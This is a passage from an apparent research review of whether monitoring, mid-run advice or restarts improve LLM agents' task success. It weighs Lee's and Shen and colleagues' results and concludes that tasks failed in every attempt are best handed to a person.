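Advice during the run was less reliable than a restart. In another comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 watched the agent and suggested corrections. This raised the success rate of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2 to 52.4 percent, but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6 to 63.4 percent. Interrupting a capable agent can evidently make it fail at a task it would otherwise have completed.

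Lee predicts a larger benefit from restarts but did not test this in an experiment. Lee defined the canonical path for each task as the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. When the same model sometimes solved a task and sometimes failed it, its successful runs stayed closer to this path. Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 percent.

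This estimate assumes that a restarted run would follow the path as closely as a successful one, but nothing in the proposal would make it do so. An ordinary new attempt at these tasks would succeed about 49 percent of the time, the average for all runs in this comparison, so the gain would be closer to 4 points than to 9. The difference between good and bad runs also became detectable only three quarters of the way through, after most of the resources had been used. And a new task has no earlier successful runs from which to work out the path.

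Shen and colleagues restarted runs at points where their measurements showed that a new run was more likely to succeed than the current one. The 240 new runs succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 26 percent for continuing. The 26 percent estimate may be slightly too low, because they chose points where the estimate was low. They calculated that restarting at the steps the judges had marked, or always at step 10, would have lowered the success rate.

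These measurements take hundreds of continuations per run, so no working agent could use them, but they do show that a well-timed restart can help. The agent was also working on tasks it had solved in two to six of eight attempts, so a new attempt had a reasonable chance of succeeding.

Many failures, however, occur on tasks that the agent fails in every attempt. Of the 150 tasks that Shen and colleagues started with, the agent failed 28 in all eight attempts, and these account for nearly three in five of all its failed runs. In Lee's data, 65 percent of model-task combinations failed in all three attempts. A restart is unlikely to help with such tasks, so the agent should hand them to a person. A monitor that predicts only whether the current run will fail doesn't give the harness enough information to choose between restarting and handing the task over.
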